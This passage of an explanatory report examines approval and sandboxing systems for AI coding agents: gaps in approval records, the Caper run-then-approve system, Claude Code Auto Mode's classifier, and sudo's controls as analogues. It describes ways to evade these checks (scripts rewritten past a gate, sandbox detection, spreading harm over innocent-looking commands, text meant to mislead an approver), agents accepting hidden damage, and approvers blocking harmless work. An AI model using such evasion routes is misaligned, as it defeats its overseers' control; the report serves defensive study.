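- Environment: it changes the settings of the session or of the user's environment. Reading an inherited value doesn't count.
- Network: it makes a connection.
- Container: it builds or uses a container, such as a Docker image.
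- MCP: it uses a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call outside tools.

These classes are too coarse to include file paths, network destinations or information about passwords and keys. A policy could use them to forbid all network access, but not to restrict a build's writes to its output directory. The researchers' prediction test also counted a file effect only when a file changed, so a script that only read the user's SSH key would not have counted.

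A normal `npm install axios` starts processes, writes files and uses the network, and so did installing the malicious release from March 2026. An approver who saw only the names of those three classes could not have told the two installs apart, even with a complete record.

### How many records had gaps

The researchers collected approval records from coding agents and from their own test harness, along with evidence of what each command did afterwards. They started with 149 attempts and removed failures and repeats, which left 111 pairs, each with one approval record and one run. The pairs cover nine ways a command can start further code, including install scripts, Docker builds, Git hooks and test files that run code when a test runner imports them.

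They checked each pair at three levels of information. The first was the record's own fields. The second added general knowledge of the command, such as the fact that installing packages writes files. The third added whatever a parser (a program that extracts information from text) could find in project files available before the decision. The last three columns show how many pairs still had a gap at each level.

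| Source of the pairs | Pairs | Record only | With command knowledge | With project files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test projects built for the study | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Shared test projects, run in five coding agents | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

The drop from 40 to 17 makes the first column look less alarming, because more than half of the gaps concern effects that anyone who knows the command would expect. The researchers encoded many approval prompts as listing only a process, but a developer who approves an install surely knows it will write files. The 17 remaining gaps are more worrying because knowing the command was not enough to foresee them.

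The zeros in the second row are partly due to the final definition of an environment effect, which excludes reading an inherited variable. A script had done this in 36 of the row's 40 pairs. Zhang and colleagues used all 40 as a control, to check that differences between coding agents did not create false gaps. Excluding the control pairs, 40 of 71 pairs had gaps. Neither fraction is an estimate of how common gaps are in everyday work, because the researchers built most of the projects to exercise these mechanisms.

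The results also differed a lot between mechanisms. Command knowledge closed every gap for Git hooks, Docker builds and the build scripts of Python and Rust packages. It closed none of the six gaps for MCP tools, and the project files then closed only two of those.

Zhang and colleagues set a much stricter standard for a proven violation, which they call a structural witness. It requires evidence that someone or something permitted the exact command, that the approval was tied to the exact project files, tools and starting state, and that the recorded run followed from it. Eight of the 40 gaps, all from public projects, had an observed permit, but none of the 40 met every requirement.

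The study found records that omitted effects, but it didn't fully prove any case in which an approval in use broke the coverage condition. This doesn't show that violations are rare, because most of the older records lacked the necessary evidence, and the researchers count missing evidence as insufficient.

Vendors' own security notices are better evidence that real products have this problem. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 advisories in which a lasting effect went beyond what an approval or policy covered. In 12 of them, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded, and nothing had to change after the approval for this to happen. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on changed, such as a script or a configuration entry. The paper includes only cases of this kind, so it can't show how common they are,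 but each was serious enough for a vendor to fix.

### Vite and a documentation tool

The 11 runs on public projects cover well-known software such as the bundler webpack, Python's package installer pip and the search tool ripgrep. The researchers chose the projects and mechanisms before they ran anything, so they could not pick cases based on their results. Two of the projects show what each level of information adds.

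Vite is a build tool for web projects. An agent working on its source code asked to run `pnpm install` with an option that keeps to the project's recorded dependency versions. The prompt in Claude Code showed the exact command, and the researchers encoded it as a process effect. After approval, pnpm ran a `postinstall` script from the project's `package.json`, which started `simple-git-hooks`, a tool that sets up Git hooks. The installation also wrote a file in `node_modules`, a file effect missing from the approval record.

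General knowledge of package installation fills this gap, since installers always write files. An approver relying on it would have listed everything the command did, plus network access, which the researchers did not observe in this run. That error is usually tolerable, but under a policy against network access it would have blocked the install.

The second case comes from a public repository of MCP servers, programs that provide tools to agents. GitHub Copilot CLI and another coding agent, Qwen Code, each called a tool that looks up documentation. The record correctly listed an MCP effect, but the answers came from a remote server, so both runs also used the network.

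Knowing the command doesn't help here, because an MCP server can be a program on the user's own computer or a service on the internet, and a call to it looks the same either way. The project's 123-byte configuration file, `.mcp.json`, shows which kind it is. In VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the entry for a remote server contains the type `http` and the server's address. An approver who had read the project's file would have expected network access.

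In a third run on the same repository, the tool never became available to the agent and nothing happened. This was the only one of the 11 runs without a gap at the first level.

### Predicting effects from project files

All of these comparisons used past runs. An approver needs the information before the command starts, so Zhang and colleagues also tested their parser as a predictor. It reads files such as `package.json`, Dockerfiles, Git hooks, MCP settings and the shell scripts they refer to, and lists the predicted effect classes.

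The researchers improved the parser on two earlier sets of projects and then froze it. The final test used 18 workflows from 18 repositories that the parser had never seen. For each of the nine mechanisms, the test included one case in which they expected further effects and one low-risk control. They recorded every prediction before running anything. One workflow failed during setup, which left 17.

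The study scored predictions by recall and precision. Recall is the share of actual effects that the prediction listed. Precision is the share of listed effects that occurred. If a build starts a process, writes a file and uses the network, but the prediction lists only the process and the file, recall is 2/3 and precision is 1. The scores below are averages over the 17 workflows.

| Measure | Command alone | Command and project files |
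|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.770 | 0.926 |
| Precision | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Workflows with exactly the right list | 9 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Missed effects | 10 | 3 |

The parser found seven more effects without lowering precision, all in the cases where the researchers expected further effects. The controls did not improve. The three effects it still missed were file changes. These figures are rough because, with only 17 workflows, a single case changes the share of exact lists by about six percentage points. On an earlier set of 12 natural workflows, an older version of the parser had a recall of only 0.694.

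Prediction is fast enough to use before every command. In a trial with `npm run build`, a Claude Code hook that ran the parser typically took about 81 milliseconds. The hook requested another approval, and Claude Code refused the command because nobody was there to answer. The trial shows that a prediction can be used in a real approval process, but not that it would help people make better decisions.

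The parser also misses some scripts that hide what they do. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the network version of `build.js` in five ways and ran the gate on each. It blocked three and wrongly allowed two, which then made the request. The test was small, with only five rewrites, all by the researchers themselves, and a determined attacker could try many more.

### The cost of asking again

Zhang and colleagues tested a policy that prompts for another approval whenever the project files show that the command will start further code, add effects or produce a warning. The policy triggered a prompt in 17 of the 18 cases. In 9 of the 17 cases that ran, the extra prompt was for a workflow that had no kind of effect beyond those expected from the command alone.

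*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users approve 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Users who already approve so many are unlikely to read another prompt on every build, so prompts at that rate would soon lose their value.

Afterwards, the researchers applied other rules to the same predictions. Seven of the workflows that ran had an effect that the command alone did not reveal, so a good rule should trigger questions about all seven and few others.

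| When the policy asks | Cases in which it asks | Revealing cases it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Any sign of further code, added effects or a warning | 17 of 18 | 7 of 7 |
| Added effects or a warning | 7 of 18 | 5 of 7 |
| Added effects, a warning or any network use | 9 of 18 | 5 of 7 |

The second rule cuts the number of prompts by more than half but lets two of the seven cases through. The third prompts more often and catches no more cases. A rule that depends on predicted effects can't trigger a prompt for an effect the parser failed to predict. Because the researchers chose these rules after the runs, they would need to test them on new projects before anyone relied on the figures.

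A prompt's content matters as well as its frequency. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be permitted when judged alone and still complete a workflow that the user forbade. It proposes a ledger that organizes the evidence around the consequence of the pending action. The ledger's monitor sharply reduced unsafe effects when it also controlled whether actions could run.

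A language model can also predict a command's effects. Wu and colleagues tested this on tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each was paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command, much like the two builds. One model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, and an automated approver then decided whether to allow the command. Harm occurred in 3.9% of the harmful tasks, down from 17.6% when the approver had no predictions. But the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, the same share as without predictions. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. When the approver instead saw effects observed in a trial run, it blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks.

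## Caper: running a command first and approving its effects

Caper (short for "consequence-aware permission") runs each shell command before anyone has approved it and bases the approval decision on what the command did. Wu and colleagues introduce the system with the example of a user who asks a coding agent to clear out old build output and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one workspace, the Makefile's `clean` target deletes only `build/`, but in another it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history.

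Caper gives the entry command, such as `make`, and everything it starts the same powers inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. After they run, the approver accepts or rejects the effects of the whole process tree, not just those of the entry command, while Caper can still undo them.

### How Caper handles a command

The agent works in a container that has no network access and has limits on memory and the number of processes. Each time the agent proposes a shell command, Caper does the following:

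1. It takes a snapshot of the container's files.
2. It runs the command under `strace -f`, a Linux tool that records the system calls of a process and all its descendants. Caper holds back the command's output, so the agent sees nothing yet.
3. It reduces the recording to a short effects report.
4. It gives a language model, the approver, the report along with the user's task, the conversation so far and the command. The approver answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
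5. If the answer is "allow", Caper keeps the container as the command left it and passes the output to the agent. If the answer is "block", Caper deletes the container, starts a new one from the snapshot and tells the agent why, with an instruction to find a safer way to do the task.

The raw recording typically takes up 62.5 KB per command, and most of it is routine, such as programs loading their libraries. For the effects report, Caper keeps lasting file changes, attempts to use the network and any output the agent would see. It also keeps reads of protected files such as private keys, even if they have no apparent effect. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. The typical report is 0.9 KB long.

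The report names the process responsible for output and network traffic, and the files that process had read beforehand. In one test the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a project script, ostensibly to check the project's dependencies. According to the report, the script read `.env`, a file in which developers often keep passwords, then printed some text and tried 16 times to reach each of three network addresses. The approver blocked it, although nothing in the command or the user's request had pointed to a problem.

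This link between a file and a message is circumstantial. It shows that a process read the file before sending something, but not that the message included what was in the file. If one process read a secret and passed it to another to send, this rule wouldn't link the file to the message, although the report would still list the read if the file was protected.

The idea of running a program first and deciding afterwards predates Caper. MIT CSAIL's *Mbox* describes a tool that redirects a program's writes to a separate directory, then lists the changed files and network contacts and lets the user commit or ignore the changes. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, presents a similar command, `try`, which collects the file changes of a whole process subtree. Both tools normally leave the decision to a person, whereas Caper has a model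 decide so that it can check every command in a long session.

### Two benchmarks

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The larger set consists of the 682 tasks that need only a shell, out of 716 in *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Each task is set in a small software project that contains a risk. Some projects have hostile instructions in their files. Others contain a dangerous shortcut the agent could take, or a warning that the requested action is unsafe, for instance because the database is live.

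They built the smaller set, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 projects in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Zhong, Liao and colleagues had made these projects to test YoloFS, a file system that lets agents undo their changes. In each of YoloFS-Ext's 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The tool may be a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program without its source code.

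The same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted the tasks under each system. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm and the share that the agent finished safely. The remaining tasks ended without harm but were not finished.

| System | SABER: harm | SABER: finished safely | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
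| Claude Code Auto Mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% |

Caper cut harm on SABER by about two thirds, but the agent also finished fewer tasks than it did without approval. It declined or stopped to ask the user in 19.1% of tasks, up from 9.1%. That may be the right response in many cases, since every SABER task contains a risk.

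The SABER percentages are mainly useful for comparing systems within this study. Hu and colleagues reported harm rates of at least 54.7% for all 13 models they tested, but left out runs in which the agent failed to do the task. Wu and colleagues also corrected some of SABER's rules for detecting harm. One rule had treated `crontab -l`, which lists scheduled jobs, as if it created a job. Under the original rules, Caper's harm rate was 9.0% and Auto Mode's was 16.0%, so the correction doesn't explain why Caper's rate was lower.

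The SABER data are also incomplete. The rates cover only tasks that received a verdict under every system, about 580 judging by the published breakdown. A large share of the missing tasks are about destroying files, a category in which only about 47 of 84 tasks remain. Hu and colleagues mention that some runs end early because the agent has wrecked its own workspace. If those are the runs that dropped out, the table omits some of the worst outcomes.

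### Claude Code Auto Mode as an approver

Auto Mode is an important comparison because it has been Claude Code's default mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that judges a command before it runs.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the output of tools, which might contain hostile instructions. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier receives the script's contents, because writing the file was a tool call. But if the script was already in the project, its contents appear only as tool output, so the classifier doesn't receive them.

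This design works well when the danger is visible in the command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. On YoloFS-Ext, where the danger is inside the tool, Auto Mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks.

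Wu and colleagues tested Auto Mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, not with Anthropic's own models, so the result may differ from what Claude Code's users get. The fairest comparison is with Caper running inside Claude Code, using the same models for the agent and the approver. Replacing Auto Mode's classifier with Caper in that setup cut harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine tenths on YoloFS-Ext.

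Anthropic now gives the classifier the repository's current status before Git commands that could discard uncommitted work. This is a small step towards judging effects, but it covers only those commands.

### Why the safe twins matter

An approver that blocked every command would get a perfect harm score on a benchmark made up only of dangerous tasks. Wu and colleagues therefore paired each dangerous task in YoloFS-Ext with a harmless "safe twin" that differs only in the tool's code, so blocking the tool's command in a twin is always a mistake.

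The comparison includes CARE, which checks commands mainly against fixed rules, and three models that classify requests or actions as safe or unsafe (Qwen3Guard, TS-Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard).

| Approver | Blocked the harmful command | Blocked the same command in the safe twin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
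| gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The approvers that judge only text blocked the harmful and safe versions about equally often, because that text usually doesn't include the code that differs between them. Making these approvers stricter would mostly block more of both. Caper blocked 86 of the 102 harmful commands and only one of the 102 safe ones.

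Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the SABER tasks, compared with 48.6% for Auto Mode. Some of Caper's blocks may have been unnecessary, but this is harder to judge because SABER has no safe twins. The low error rate on YoloFS-Ext comes from tiny projects in which the harm is obvious, such as a source file reduced to a single comment. A real build might change thousands of files, making it harder to tell which changes the user wanted.

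An agent can continue a task after one of its commands is blocked. In one case the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, but the Makefile target also deleted three tables. Auto Mode allowed the command, and the project lost the tables. With Caper, the report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver blocked the command because the smaller file suggested data loss and there was no backup. The agent then read the migration script, made a backup and ran the script without the Makefile.

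### Predicted and observed effects

Running every command in a sandbox requires a lot of infrastructure, and an approver could instead rely on the model predictions described earlier. The predicting model could follow references between files, up to three levels deep. The table shows, for each type of tool, the harm rate in the dangerous tasks and how often the approver blocked the safe twins.

| What the approver saw | Harm | Twins blocked: script | Twins blocked: Makefile | Twins blocked: chain of scripts | Twins blocked: compiled program | All twins blocked |
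|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 65.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 46.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 100.0% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1.0% |

Prediction did slightly better on harm (four tasks against eight), but that difference could easily be chance. The difference in false alarms is much larger. The predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every safe one. It also blocked about half of the safe scripts and Makefiles, which is more surprising because these are short and readable. A better predictor, or an approver with less cautious instructions, might well do better on readable code, but compiled programs would remain difficult.

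More context didn't always help. When the approver saw only the command and its observed effects, without the user's request or the conversation, harm fell to 1.0% and there were no false blocks. Perhaps the conversation gave the approver reasons to excuse damage that was obvious from the effects. The result probably wouldn't carry over to tasks in which the user wants something deleted, because an approver can't recognize those without the request.

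Caper's results depend on the quality of both the effects report and the approver. When the report omitted the changed lines, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, because an overwritten file then appeared only as a file of a different size. With a weaker model as approver, adding the effects report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised harm from 25.5% to 33.3%.

### YoloFS and undoing changes afterwards

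YoloFS also records what a command changes, but it lets the agent judge the changes first. It stages every change, keeping it separate from the user's real files (FLOWSH, another research system, also stages file changes). After each command, the agent sees a list of changes and can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can also pause a process that tries to open a sensitive file and ask the user.

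Zhong and colleagues tested Caper with Claude Code on 11 tasks with hidden damage. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, which stayed staged for the user to review. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging directory and then deleted the original, and Claude took this for normal deployment behavior.

In Wu and colleagues' larger test, the agent went back to an earlier state in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks where it never went back, 33 ended in harm. So undoing works well when the agent does it, but the agent often doesn't undo the harm from its own commands. Caper has a separate model decide whether to undo a command. It also undoes only the blocked command and explains the problem, which may be why the agent safely finished 60.8% of the dangerous tasks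 with Caper, compared with 22.5% with YoloFS.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS as designed, because Wu and colleagues judged the staged files before any user had reviewed them and left out the prompts for sensitive files. The 35.3% harm rate therefore measures harm that a reviewer would still have to catch. It's a reasonable measure for an agent that works unattended, but a careful user of the full system could do better. On SABER, YoloFS had slightly more harm than no approval at all. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credential theft, which can't be undone, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

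### Time and money

The approver typically took 3.2 seconds to decide, about as long as the same model took without an effects report. The sandbox added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. Ten allowed commands would therefore add about 37 seconds to a task. The models cost $0.019 per SABER task, compared with $0.006 for an agent without approval, and most of the increase comes from the approver.

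This overhead would probably grow in larger projects, because Caper scans the workspace before and after every command. The agent also sees no output until a command finishes. If the approver blocks a test suite that ran for ten minutes, those ten minutes are lost.

### What a trial run can miss

Zhang and colleagues' coverage condition applies to every run that a command could lead to. Caper avoids this requirement by approving a run instead of a command. It keeps the files from the run that the approver judged, and it checks the command again each time the agent uses it. But a program can be harmless in the container and do harm later on a developer's laptop or a company's server, where Caper isn't running. The approver is instructed to look for code that will run at a later build or startup, but it can only catch such code if the report contains some sign of it.

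Network access is harder to handle, because restoring a snapshot can't undo a message that has already been sent. Caper therefore turns the network off, which also stops `npm install` from downloading anything. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing chosen sites such as package registries, since Caper can roll back whatever a command downloads from them. But data can also leave through these sites. The Shai-Hulud worm published new packages to npm's registry, and the Nx attackers uploaded stolen files to GitHub. Wu and colleagues also suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder, but a build that needs the real download would then fail.

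Caper also has trouble with programs that keep running, because its snapshot contains files but not the memory of running processes. If the approver allowed a command that starts a database server and then blocked the next command, the new container would have the server's files but no running server. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes this mismatch as an unavoidable result of restoring only part of a sandbox's state. *TenonAgent* (2026) avoids it by rebuilding a sandbox only when every descendant process has ended, and otherwise keeping the sandbox running.

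Each system attempted each task only once, and both the agent and the approver can act differently on another run. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain Caper's lead over Auto Mode. The 95% confidence intervals for harm on SABER are 5.0–9.1% for Caper and 12.2–18.0% for Auto Mode, and the intervals on YoloFS-Ext are even further apart.

Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how Caper works. Such an attacker could write a program that detects the sandbox, spread a harmful change over several commands that each look innocent, or print text meant to mislead the approver. Caper tells the approver to ignore instructions in the report, but a model may not always comply. Lamprou and colleagues intend `try` for everyday mistakes and accidents, and exclude programs designed to evade it. Caper's results support a similar use, since the tools in YoloFS-Ext hide their harm from someone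 reading the command but don't try to hide it from a trace.

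## Sudo: rules for the programs that an approved program starts

Caper evaluates a whole process tree after it has run. Sudo, a much older Unix tool, can check each program in the tree just before it starts. An administrator uses sudo to let particular users run particular commands with the rights of another account, usually root, which can change almost anything on the system. The administrator writes the rules in advance in a file called `sudoers`.

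Like a coding agent's approval, a sudo rule names an entry command, which may start other commands. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, the manual for these rules, warns that an approved program is "free to do whatever it pleases, including run other programs". Many editors, mail programs and pagers (programs that show text one screen at a time) let the user start a shell, which also has root's rights. The manual calls it "often unworkable" to refuse approval to every program with this feature, because so many have it.

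### The default: descendants run as root

Suppose that Maria looks after the message users see when they log in. The message is in `/etc/motd`, which only root can change, so the administrator adds this rule:

```
maria ALL = /usr/bin/vi /etc/motd
```

`ALL` means the rule applies on every machine. When Maria types `sudo vi /etc/motd`, sudo compares the program and its argument with the rule, prompts her for her password and starts the editor vi as root. If she starts a shell from vi, the shell also runs as root, and sudo's log contains only the vi command. She can also use vi to change files other than the one named in the rule.

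Sudo withholds some of what a child process normally inherits. By default, it starts the command with a minimal environment and closes all open files except the three standard ones for input, output and errors. So an access token in Maria's environment doesn't normally reach vi.

A sudo rule can also include a digest, a short fingerprint of the program file, so that the rule stops matching if the file changes. The manual's example is a backup script in a directory that the user who runs it can write to. The digest covers only the named file, so the script could still start another program that someone had changed. Claude Code's saved rule for `npm test *` doesn't check whether the tests have changed.

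### noexec: no new programs

With the `NOEXEC` tag, vi still runs as root but can't start another program:

```
maria ALL = NOEXEC: /usr/bin/vi /etc/motd
```

*Sudo version 1.6.8 now available* (Miller, 2004) announced the tag in August 2004. The tag relied on library preloading. Most programs start other programs by calling functions in a shared library, which the system loads along with the program. Sudo sets an environment variable, usually `LD_PRELOAD`, that makes the system load sudo's own library first. That library has functions with the same names that only return an error. The method doesn't affect statically linked programs, which carry their own copies of the library code.

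Since sudo 1.8.18p1, noexec on Linux has used a system-call filter, which Miller (2016) describes in *sudo 1.8.18p1 released* as "more robust". The kernel now blocks a program's request to run another program, so the library that the first program uses no longer matters. Sudo-rs, a newer version of sudo written in Rust, takes the same approach. Trifecta Tech Foundation's *trifectatechfoundation/sudo-rs v0.2.7* says that its filter should also work on statically linked programs. Ubuntu's *Sudo-rs is now default for Questing Quokka* announced the switch to sudo-rs for Ubuntu 25.10.

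With noexec, Maria can't use any feature of vi that needs another program, such as sorting lines with `sort`. That matters little when she is editing a short message, but `make test` would fail at once because `make` couldn't start the compiler. Even with noexec, vi itself can still overwrite other files as root.

### intercept: the same rules for every new program

Sudo 1.9.8, released in 2021, added an option between these two extremes. With the `INTERCEPT` tag, sudo checks every program that vi tries to start against the `sudoers` rules, allows or denies it, and logs the result. According to *sudo 1.9.8p1 released* (Miller, 2021), the main purpose is to restrict shells that run with elevated privileges.

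Maria's only rule allows vi with one file, so sudo would refuse to let her start a shell from vi. It would also refuse many harmless requests. The project's blog, Sudo (2021), demonstrates this with a rule that allows everything except shells. In its example, a user opens `/etc/issue` in vi and tries to list files with `ls`. Sudo refuses because vi runs other programs through a shell, so the actual command is `/bin/bash -c /bin/ls`.

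If the administrator allows the shell, intercept can check the programs it starts but not the commands the shell runs itself. It also can't limit which files the shell reads or writes. A root shell can therefore do a lot of damage even if sudo refuses every program it tries to start.

Sudo also treats a descendant's command as if the user had run it through sudo directly. If the administrator allows a helper program because vi needs it, Maria can run that helper as root from her own prompt too. She needs permission for the helper only when vi starts it, but a rule that names just the helper can't express that condition.

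There are two ways to intercept a new program:

- Library preloading works much as it did for noexec, except that the replacement functions ask sudo for a decision. It has the same problem with statically linked programs.
- Tracing, which version 1.9.11 added in 2022, works only on Linux. A filter catches each `execve` call, and sudo uses `ptrace`, the kernel's interface for debuggers, to examine the call and decide. Sudo (2022) explains that this also covers statically linked programs. Sudo now uses tracing wherever the system supports it.

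Even with tracing, a program might change the details of its request after sudo has approved them. *sudo 1.9.12 released* (Miller, 2022) describes a second check against this. Sudo lets `execve` finish but holds the new program before it can do anything, and compares its path, arguments and environment with the approved ones. If they differ, sudo kills the process. Library preloading has no equivalent check, and tracing still misses a less common system call for starting programs.

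Some software doesn't work under intercept. On the author's machine, `vipw`, a tool for editing the password file, failed under version 1.9.8 even with no rules restricting it. In tracing mode, intercept breaks debuggers and system-call tracers, including `strace`, which Caper uses for its recordings. The second check also kills the child processes of any program that changes its root directory, because their file paths no longer match sudo's.

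### log_subcmds: a record of what ran

Version 1.9.8 also introduced `log_subcmds`, which logs new programs without checking them against the rules. The administrator keeps Maria's original rule and adds a line for vi:

```
Defaults!/usr/bin/vi log_subcmds
```

If Maria now starts a shell, it still runs as root, but the log has an entry for the shell and for each program started from it. Sudo (2021) presents this as a way to find out whether an administrator who opened vi only edited a file. Logging uses the same mechanism as intercept, so it can't record a shell's built-in commands and stops debuggers from working.

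A log only helps if someone reads it, and by then the damage may be done. The log could still be a useful first step towards intercept, because it would show which programs vi normally starts and therefore which ones the rules need to allow. Storing the log on another server is safer, since a root process can usually change files on its own machine. Sudo has been able to send the log to another server since version 1.9.

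### sudoedit: an editor without root's rights

The release that introduced noexec also introduced sudoedit, which seems the best solution for Maria. The rule is:

```
maria ALL = sudoedit /etc/motd
```

When Maria runs `sudoedit /etc/motd`, sudo makes a temporary copy of the file and opens it in an editor of her choice. The editor runs with her own rights. When she closes it, sudo updates the original file from the copy. Only the copying needs root's rights, so a shell that she starts from the editor gives her no extra rights. Miller (2004) announced the test version in *sudo 1.6.8 beta 1 is now available* and promised a way to give users edit access "without worrying about them starting a shell".

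The manual warns administrators never to grant sudoedit for a file in a directory that the user can write to, and sudoedit now refuses such files by default. Sudoedit doesn't check what the user writes. That hardly matters for a login message, but editing some configuration files lets the user choose programs that a system service will later start as root.

The table compares what happens in Maria's case under each option.

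| Option | Introduced | Maria starts a shell from the editor | The editor opens another file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | It runs as root, and the log doesn't mention it | With root's rights |
| noexec | 1.6.8 (2004) | It doesn't start | With root's rights |
| intercept | 1.9.8 (2021) | Sudo refuses it unless a rule allows it | With root's rights |
| log_subcmds | 1.9.8 (2021) | It runs as root, and sudo logs it | With root's rights |
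| sudoedit | 1.6.8 (2004) | It runs with Maria's rights | With Maria's rights |

Sudoedit works because editing a file splits into a long part that needs no special rights and a short part that needs them. Homebrew's separate fetch and install phases divide an installation in a similar way. Many builds are harder to divide, because a Makefile can mix downloading, compiling and testing in any order.

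### Command rules in coding agents

The command rules of coding agents are closest to sudo's default. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a tool run without a prompt, an ask rule always prompts, and a deny rule blocks the tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A broad deny rule for `aws *` therefore also blocks a command that a narrower rule allows. In `sudoers`, by contrast, the last matching rule decides, so the order of the lines matters.

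UT Austin's slides include the allow rule `Bash(git status*)`, which matches shell tool calls whose command starts with `git status`, such as `git status --short`. According to the blog post *Stop asking me* (2026), if the agent joins several commands on one line, Claude Code checks each of them separately. The post's author wrote more than 80 patterns but kept getting prompts for combined commands. A typical one changed directory, fetched new commits with Git and displayed the latest five. The author gave up on the patterns and allowed commands much more broadly.

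Checking the parts of a line separately differs from sudo's intercept option because every part is still text that the agent wrote. Anthropic's documentation lists six stages for a tool request, in order: hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and a function supplied by the developer. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code places the rule check inside the Claude Code process, before the tool runs. Git can start helper programs, such as a pager for long output, and the `git status` rule does not control them. Text matching is also unreliable in general, and the sudoers manual calls its lists of forbidden commands "advisory at best".

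In Codex, a rule consists of the first words of a command, such as `git` and `status`, and a decision to allow the command, prompt the user or forbid it. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. According to OpenAI's documentation, an allowed command runs outside the sandbox. An allow rule in Codex can therefore give the command and its descendants access they would otherwise lack, which makes it more like a sudo rule than an allow rule in Claude Code is. Someone who accepts a suggested rule just to avoid another prompt could easily miss this.

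### Checking every process in a build

A coding agent could use sudo's intercept approach and check every descendant process against its command rules. This would close the gap in YUL, which can't check an `npm install` that a Makefile starts. In the Nx attack, a rule that let an install start only a shell, npm, Node and a compiler would have blocked GitHub's command-line tool and the coding agents. But the install script's own code could still have read the user's files, because reading a file doesn't start a new program.

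A large build can start thousands of processes, so the time for each decision matters. The rough totals below are for a build with 5,000 processes, with decisions made one after another. The times for a fixed rule and a person are assumed. The other two are typical times for a single command, one measured by Zhang and colleagues and the other by Wu and colleagues.

| Approver | Time for one decision | Time for 5,000 decisions |
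|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 1 millisecond | 5 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues' parser | 81 milliseconds | 7 minutes |
| Caper's language model | 3.2 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| Person | 5 seconds | 7 hours |

Only fixed rules look fast enough to check every process in a build, even if automatic checks run in parallel, as build processes often do, and an approver reuses its decisions for identical commands. A person or a model could handle the few cases that the rules don't cover, but the build would have to wait for each answer.

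The sudo project gives no figures for how much intercept slows programs. According to the Arch Linux manual, it may delay shell scripts that run many commands, but the overhead is usually not noticeable in an editor or an interactive shell. Since version 1.9.12, sudo no longer repeats one set of account checks for every descendant, because Miller found that doing so carried "a substantial performance penalty". An earlier release fixed a problem that made shell scripts very slow on some systems, including IBM's AIX (Miller, 2022, *sudo 1.9.11p3 released*).

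Sudo's notes for version 1.9.17p2 describe a crash under intercept when a single argument or environment value was longer than a memory page, usually 4,096 bytes. A complicated build could plausibly have triggered it, because `make` often passes a whole line of a Makefile to a shell as one argument. The bug dated from version 1.9.12 and went unfixed for more than two years.

Deciding what the rules should allow is a more basic problem. Useful rules for `make test` have to allow the shell, `make`, the compiler and the test program. The compiler's arguments change from file to file, so its rule would probably have to accept almost any arguments. A digest can't help with the test program, because the build has only just created it. All four would therefore pass the check and keep the same access to files and the network.

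Intercept would be most useful for detecting a program that a build shouldn't start, such as a second coding agent. Limiting what the expected programs do requires control over files and network connections. A sandbox applies that control to a command and all its child processes, whatever their names.

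## Claude Code and Codex: a sandbox that every child process inherits

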